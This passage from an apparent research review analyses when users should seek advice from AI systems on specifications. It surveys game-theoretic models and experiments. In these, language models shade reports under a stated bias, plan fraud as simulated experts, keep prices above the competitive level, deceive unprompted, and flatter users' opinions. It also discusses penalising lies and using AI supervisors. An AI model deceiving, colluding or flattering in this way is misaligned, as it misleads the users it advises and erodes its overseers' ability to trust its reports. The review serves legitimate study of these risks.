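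The copies can still differ if they receive different instructions or if their answers depend heavily on chance. They also may not care about each other's rewards, but in the aligned setting each would still benefit if all of them stayed silent before the award. Hanson's own list of factors that make agency harder includes easy coordination between agents, which gives some support to the concern about coordination. UK AISI lists the meaning of "independence" between models as an open problem for safety schemes that rely on it.

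A second opinion from another company's model is only a partial remedy. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Shared errors make a second opinion less useful even when every model is honest and none collude.

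Collina and colleagues give conditions under which competition does protect the user. Her utility must be close to a weighted average of the systems' utilities, plus a constant. Suppose she wants a system of size *t*, one adviser gains most from *t* + *b* and another from *t* − *b*. The average of their utilities is

−½(*a* − *t* − *b*)² − ½(*a* − *t* + *b*)² = −(*a* − *t*)² − *b*²

The two biases cancel in a weighted average of the advisers' utilities, leaving the principal's own utility minus a constant. Collina and colleagues prove that competition between the advisers can then serve her as well as a perfectly aligned adviser would, provided that such an adviser could have led her to the best decision. No weighted average removes the bias if both advisers favour larger systems, as may be true of sellers who all charge by the token.

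Collina and colleagues also tested how often such averages exist. On three datasets, the best weighted average matched the target preferences better than any single model did. Two of the tests used variations on one prompt, which makes the errors likely to fall on different sides of the target. The third compared models' answers with people's answers in opinion surveys, so it is better evidence about the models people use.

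### When checking makes talk costly

A false recommendation takes an AI system no more computation to produce than a true one of the same length. A forty-page requirements document shows that a human consultant has done some work, but it is a poor signal of effort from a language model, which can produce one in minutes. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) warns that the appearance of competence can dilute an AI system's costly signals.

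Training can penalize lies that later checks reveal. Suppose a check reveals the best specification with probability *q*, and training then deducts *L* from the system's reward if its recommendation was false. Lying raises the expected reward only if it gains more than *qL*. In Onderstal and Yang's experiment, an early lie in the aligned setting gained a supplier about 4.2 points for each step, while a late lie in the misaligned setting gained the winner about 17.5. If one check in ten succeeds, penalties of about 42 and 175 would remove these gains.

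A human supplier might refuse a contract with a possible penalty of 175, three times the average price of the project. A training penalty costs no money, and Bergemann and colleagues treat rewards as free and unlimited in some of their results. In the uniform-quadratic case, a designer who knows the bias can cancel it with a reward that falls by 2*b* for each unit of size, since

−(*a* − *t* − *b*)² − 2*ba* = −(*a* − *t*)² + terms that do not depend on *a*

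After this change, the system gains most from the size that suits the user, so it has no reason to mislead her. If the true bias is 0.05 and the designer estimates it at 0.03, a bias of 0.02 remains. Crawford and Sobel's model then allows five informative messages instead of three.

Tests can show that a clinic's booking software works as specified, but they rarely show whether another specification would have served the clinic better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall an example from contract theory in which a garage pays its mechanics for each completed repair. The garage can count repairs but cannot easily judge a diagnosis, so the mechanics recommend unnecessary repairs. Rewarding an AI system for completed software during training could similarly lead it to recommend software that clients don't need.

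Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider whether a system's willingness to ask for human input could signal its alignment, because a badly aligned system loses more reward when it is corrected. A designer would have to look at which decisions the system brings to the user as well as how many, since it could ask only where a correction would reduce its reward very little.

### Who can commit

Someone who reads a recommendation in a chat window and then decides has made no commitment, so the fifth premise holds. The premise is weaker when a user gives a coding agent a budget and permissions and leaves it to work. This is restricted delegation, and Bergemann and colleagues derive a best cap of 1 − *b* for an unbiased overseer, the same as in the earlier case of the firm and its supplier. But if the user can stop the work and change the design, the system's choice is still partly a recommendation.

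Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a model by Aghion and Tirole (1997) in which an agent has less reason to gather information if a well-informed principal may overrule it. A principal who stays uninformed can more credibly promise not to interfere. A user who cannot read code may therefore find it easier than a programmer to commit to leaving the system alone, but she also loses the chance to catch a bad choice. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) concludes that it can be rational to delegate particular kinds of problem to a moderately misaligned system, but that delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment.

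Developers can commit to much more, because they set the rewards and permissions. They can also assign a second AI system to supervise the first. In one example from Bergemann and colleagues, the supervisor has a bias of 0.1. The system it supervises has a bias of 0.3 with probability *p* and otherwise none. The supervisor can see that bias, and its developer decides how much power to give it. Their formulas imply these expected losses for the human:

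| The supervisor may | Expected loss | Best when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or block the system | 0.09*p* | Below about 9% |
| Limit what the system may choose | 0.0027 + 0.0607*p* | About 9% to 12% |
| Set the system's rewards | 0.01 | Above about 12% |

A more powerful supervisor corrects more of the supervised system's bias but imposes more of its own. Bergemann and colleagues show that a carefully chosen menu of rewards can avoid this trade-off. The menu deters the supervisor from misreporting the supervised system's bias, because a false report leads that system to take extreme actions that the supervisor dislikes. This works in the model because the supervisor diagnoses the bias perfectly, but in practice an honest mistake could trigger the same extreme actions.

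Developers' commitments may not last, because they revise rewards and permissions as they learn more. Bergemann and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

The adviser's side may be able to commit as well. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses the cheap-talk model because language models usually give advice after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind themselves to a policy that outsiders could verify. Collina and colleagues instead treat a company that releases a model with fixed weights as committed to a rule for every conversation. This is closer to *Bayesian persuasion*, in which the sender chooses a reporting rule before learning the facts.

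An AI model's weights commit it to a way of responding, but a user who doesn't understand that commitment has little reason to trust the advice. Collina and colleagues assume that the user knows the rule each system follows. In one version of their model, she tries all the systems and then uses only the one that serves her best. In equilibrium, this gives her nearly what a perfectly aligned adviser would, as long as her utility is close to a weighted average of the systems' utilities. A company that makes the same kind of purchase hundreds of times could run such a trial if it can measure the results and the seller does not change the model afterwards, but a clinic that buys only one booking system could not.

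## How language models behave as advisers on specifications

Researchers have tested language models in many of the roles in this theory, including advisers with a stated bias, experts who diagnose a problem and sell the treatment, competing sellers, and agents whose clients left out part of the specification. Most of these experiments vary how far the model's goal departs from the user's, and a few vary when information arrives. None varies both for an adviser on a specification, so they test only parts of Onderstal and Yang's rule about when to ask.

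### Advice with a stated bias

*Truthful AI Advisors* put eight language models in the supplier's place in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model saw the state, the bias *b* and both parties' payoffs, and then sent one message. The study estimated how much a receiver could infer about the state from a model's messages after learning how that model used them. The measure runs from 0, when the messages give no information about the state, to 1, when they identify it.

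| Bias *b* | Information in equilibrium | Information from the models | Receiver's loss in equilibrium | Receiver's loss if she believes every report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 |

The models' advice became less informative as the bias grew, as Cai and Wang found with people, but it stayed far more informative than it would be in the best equilibrium. The models usually added the bias to the state and reported the sum rather than a vague interval. When *b* was 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum.

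A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it from each report. The last column gives the loss, *b*², of a receiver who instead takes each report at face value. She builds exactly what the adviser wants, as under full delegation, and still loses less than half of what she would lose in equilibrium. With these models as advisers, both receivers do better than the theory predicts.

The models did not give vague advice, although some of them were able to. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. The four models that do not reason at length before answering almost never named one. Some of the correct answers may be recall, because the formula for the intervals is standard and probably appears in training data. When the researchers gave an impossible number of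 intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash used the true equilibrium intervals with any regularity, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

Using the intervals made the models' own results worse in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias, because the receiver had already adjusted to each model's habits. Accurate reports therefore also gave the models better results, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do when vague reports work better for them. It tests misalignment but not timing, since it involves no contract.

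*Read, Then Shade?* (Hasani Balyani, 2026) used a simpler receiver, a client who moves to exactly the number the adviser reports. Four small models that can read images reported the position of a red circle on a scale from 0 to 20. The prompt offered a simulated payment that was highest if the client ended up three units to one side of the circle. When the prompt also stated the circle's position in words, two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 7B, shifted their reports by exactly three units in all 120 scenes. When the 3B model had to read the position from the picture, it shifted its report by exactly three units in only 87 scenes, although it could read every picture correctly.

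The payment seems to have worked partly as an instruction. A model told that it earns most by shifting its report by three may take this as a request to do so, which is different from having learned through training that exaggeration is rewarded. The wording also mattered a great deal. Under one of five descriptions of the payment, the 3B model almost never shifted its report by the amount that earned the most. Like *Truthful AI Advisors*, this experiment varies misalignment but not timing.

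### Which instructions change the advice

Appeals to honesty had little effect in either experiment. *Truthful AI Advisors* found a negligible difference between telling the models to maximise their own payoff and telling them that honesty was important. When Hasani Balyani told the models that the client wanted the true value, three of the four still shifted every report based on text.

A general instruction to be strategic also had little effect in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), where competing agents wrote both private and public comments, so the researchers could see what they withheld. The instruction increased withholding by less than one word on average, an effect that was only marginally significant. The researchers could not tell whether the agents were unwilling to deceive or unable to plan it. Permission to deceive had a clearer effect in *Is Lying an Emergent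 Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), where agents in a sustainability game told each other what they intended to do. The agents already deceived each other without permission, and explicit permission increased the deception.

Changing the model's objective matters much more. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), GPT-5.1 played both sides of a market for repairs or medical treatment. Each customer had a small or a large problem with equal probability. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only the small problem, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved either. Four experts posted prices for the two treatments, and four customers each chose an expert or left. A solution was worth 10 to the customer, and leaving was worth 1.6.

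Customers chose an expert on price alone and then had to accept whatever treatment it picked, which resembles delegation after the contract is awarded more than advice. The experiment varied the expert's objective but not the timing.

When there were no rules on treatment or charges, experts instructed to maximise their own payoff always planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, as did experts with no stated objective. Experts instructed to care only about fairness, or only about the total payoff, rarely planned any fraud. The result for experts with no stated objective may not apply to an ordinary assistant, because the model was always prompted to act as a participant and find a strategy for the game.

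In another version, experts had to charge for the treatment they provided. An expert with the same margin on both treatments then gains nothing from choosing the wrong one. The self-interested experts set prices of 5 and 9 on average, which left a margin of 3 on each treatment, but they still planned widespread fraud. So removing the gain from bad advice may not be enough to produce good advice. In Onderstal and Yang's aligned setting, the winner has a stronger reason to be honest, because it loses money if the buyer builds in the wrong place.

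Reputation did not reliably help when the same agents met for 16 rounds. When customers could recognise individual experts, the total income of groups with default experts rose from $234 to $322. But with self-interested experts, customers' income fell from $160 to $55. The customers kept returning to experts who had cheated them as long as prices were low.

Disclosing the objective may help more. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) put human customers in the same kind of market and varied whether they could see the model's objective. According to Erlei and Meub, experts who cared about their customers could win business from selfish rivals by handing their decisions to a model whose objective customers could see. When customers could not see the objective, they trusted models less than human experts. These experiments also concern misalignment rather than timing.

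A model can also take on the interests of someone inside the firm that uses it. In an example from *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a chief executive's bonus depended on operating income of $9.8 million. The forecast was $30,000 short, and ending a research programme would save $75,000. The models could mention such a bonus openly and treat it as a business reason for the decision instead of a conflict of interest. A buyer who asks her own firm's system for a specification may therefore get one that suits whoever wrote the system's instructions. This example also tests misalignment without varying the timing of the advice.

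In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) studied how language models communicate when the listener can check some claims. Five models played senders and receivers with partly conflicting interests in recruitment, insurance and used-car sales. Each explicit claim reduced the sender's payoff, and a lie exposed by a check brought a further penalty. Receivers had a limited budget for checks, which were always accurate. Senders moved between inventing facts, exaggerating and leaving things out as the scope for checking changed. Models that did well as senders often did poorly as receivers, so a buyer should not assume that a persuasive model would also be good at questioning a supplier. The experiment varied how much the receiver could verify, but not the timing of the sender's advice.

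### Coordination between competing models

Onderstal and Yang predict that early advice fails in the aligned setting partly because suppliers could withhold information together. Pricing experiments give indirect evidence about whether language models would do this without an agreement. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) lists reports of models that kept prices above the competitive level, divided markets and coordinated in auctions. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) scored the sellers' written plans as well as their prices, to distinguish open agreement from tacit coordination.

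In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), sellers instructed to value future profits priced above the competitive level, while short-sighted sellers did not. The reported prices were 22% above that level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Onderstal and Yang's auctions had three suppliers, a number at which coordination was strong in this study. Coordination broke down when a language model faced a seller that used Q-learning, a much simpler learning algorithm. This result does not establish that language models from different companies would also fail to coordinate.

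High prices do not prove collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* points out that collusion depends on how sellers would respond to a rival who undercuts them, and prices alone cannot show this.

Withholding advice may be easier to sustain than a high price. A seller can gain by undercutting its rivals, so the rivals need some way to deter it. A supplier in the aligned setting gains nothing by revealing the buyer's best location early, so no threat of punishment is needed. The pricing experiments involve a conflict between sellers and customers, but they contain no advice, so they do not test the effect of its timing.

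### Clarifying questions before and during the work

In software, the user often knows something about the specification that the language model does not. She may have left it out of her instructions, so the model has to ask. Information then flows from the principal to the agent, as in Blume and colleagues' model of contract clauses. However, the experiments assume that the principal always answers truthfully.

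*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to shorten 500 reports of real software faults until important details were missing. Six models then tried to repair the code. In one condition, the prompt required them to question a simulated user who had the full report. This improved their results by up to 74% over working from the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report performance, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

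The models did not ask questions unless explicitly prompted to. Even when the prompt encouraged questions, most models could not tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4, with 89% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 3.5, with 84%. Newer models may do better. The study tests whether asking questions helps, but it does not test the effects of timing or misalignment.

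In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied timing by removing one piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplying it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of steps. The missing information might be the goal, such as what the model should deliver, or an input, such as which data to use. The table gives the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to real code.

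| When the model gets the missing information | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

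On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early helped almost as much as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. On SWE-Bench Pro, even information that arrived 90% of the way through helped, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Each column of the table is based on only 18 to 28 model-task pairs, so small differences mean little. On a third set of tasks, from a simulated office, models rarely succeeded even with full instructions, and timing made no clear difference.

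Gulati and colleagues also recorded when models asked questions on their own initiative in 300 sessions of office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, so asking more often did not mean better results.

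Late information loses value here because the model has already built on a wrong assumption. In the office tasks, the share of earlier steps wasted rose from zero to 21.7% as the information came later. The experiment tests timing without any misalignment, so the model's incentives don't explain the loss.

The finding is compatible with asking for advice after the award, because a task can be awarded before work on it starts. According to *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now offer a planning mode, in which they settle the specification with the user before changing any code. By then the user has given the agent the task, but the agent has not yet started building what could be the wrong design. *SpecBench* notes that standard software benchmarks do not measure how well agents settle specifications with users. It addresses skill at specification and does not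 test timing or misalignment.

Asking questions also takes effort, and the agent that asks may not be the one that benefits. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which one model makes the effort to query, while the answer mainly helps the next model in its team. This conflict over effort is closer to the case of the consultant who has to investigate than to that of the supplier who already knows, and the timing of advice plays no part in it.

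### Advice that follows the user's opinion

Language models also tend to agree with the user, which is called *sycophancy*. This distorts advice even when no specification benefits the model more than another. Suppose a system of size 0.40 would suit a clinic best, but the manager says she was thinking of 0.70. A model that moves halfway towards her opinion recommends 0.55. If she had said 0.20, it would have recommended 0.30. She cannot correct this by subtracting a fixed bias, because the error depends on what she said and how much weight the model gave it. A model that only repeats her opinion gives her no information, as in a babbling equilibrium.

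Sycophancy seems to be universal among current models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model tested gave more considerations for the user's view than against it, and that sycophancy had not changed significantly since 2024. But making a chatbot more sycophantic did not make people's choices more extreme, so flattering advice does not always change what people do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites experiments in which models giving personal advice approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

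Training on human judgments may be one cause of sycophancy. *PARROT* (2025) reports an estimate, based on about 15,000 comparisons between answers, that matching the user's beliefs made an answer about 6% more likely to be preferred. Agreement is not always a fault, since the user may be right. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers rarely ask users how they perceive the answers, and that sycophancy is hard to separate from related behaviour.

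A user can reduce sycophancy by asking her question before she reveals a preference. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which sycophancy was much higher when the prompt was not a question, and higher still when the user wrote in the first person. "How much capacity does a clinic of this size need?" is therefore safer than "I think we need the large server." Asking three copies of the model does not help if all three prompts contain the same opinion.

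None of these studies compares advice the user seeks before a contract with advice she seeks after it. Timing could matter because she has often written down her own design by the time she awards the contract. The model's advice may then be more sycophantic after the award than before it, even if its other incentives have not changed.

### An experiment with all four treatments

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) probably has the closest existing design. Taylor and Bergen had 18 models play two-player games with two actions per player. The model chose first and sent a message about its choice, and then the other player moved. They made the payoffs competitive, cooperative or all zero. Separately, they let the other player move first, so that the message could not influence that player's move. Every model misrepresented its choice in at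 least some conditions, and models were generally more likely to do so when it could benefit them. Models that reasoned better tended to do so more.

This study tests misalignment and timing separately, and its messages concern the model's own action rather than which specification is best for someone else. Sending the message after the listener has decided removes its influence on the decision, whereas awarding a contract changes which message benefits the sender.

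No known experiment fills this gap, but Onderstal and Yang's design could do so with few changes. Three language models would replace the suppliers in the same four treatments. The table shows how the treatments would distinguish three kinds of adviser.

| Treatment | Follows its incentives | Always reports X | Considers only its own cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, before the auction | Hides X | Names X | Names X |
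| Aligned, after the auction | Names X | Names X | Names X |
| Misaligned, before the auction | Names X | Names X | Avoids X |
| Misaligned, after the auction | Hides X | Names X | Avoids X |

A single number would summarise the effect of timing. It is the change in the share of advice naming X from before the auction to after it in the aligned setting, minus the same change in the misaligned setting. This number is zero for a model that always names X and for one that responds only to its own cost. It is about 133 percentage points for a model that follows its incentives, if hiding X means naming a location at random. For the students in Guangzhou it was about 60 points, nearly all of it from the aligned setting.

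The prompt should describe the costs and the auction without stating which location pays the supplier most. Otherwise the experiment would repeat the problem in Hasani Balyani's study, where the payment may have served as an instruction. A second version could show the models what they would earn at each location. If early advice in the misaligned setting became honest only in that version, the obstacle would be calculating the earnings, which is also one explanation for the students' failure. The researchers should change the story and the numbers between groups, because Onderstal and Yang's paper may be in the models' training data and because small changes in wording can reverse a result.

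If the buyer is free to ignore the advice, the suppliers may have no reason to think about what they recommend, as happened in Guangzhou. So a first round could use a buyer programmed to build wherever at least two suppliers recommend, and otherwise at Middle. Later rounds could use human buyers, who would have to decide how far to trust the models. To measure sycophancy, the buyer in half of the groups could state a guess about X before asking for advice.

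Each treatment should also compare three copies of one model with three models from different companies. If copies hide X together more often than mixed groups do, that would support the worry that copies act as a coalition. The suppliers should choose from the same four messages as the students, so researchers can score the advice directly. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, the original program for interpreting free-form messages confused interval numbers with positions on the scale and classed an informative model as nearly uninformative.

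Prompting a model to play a supplier can show whether it understands the incentives and acts on them, but not whether ordinary training creates such incentives. To test that, researchers would have to train models on the suppliers' earnings, rewarding some for the whole sequence of advice, auction and work and others for each stage separately. They could then test both groups on new projects without mentioning any payment. If only the models trained on the whole sequence changed their advice after the contract was awarded, the timing rule would depend on how developers reward their systems, and a user would need to know that before deciding when to ask for advice.
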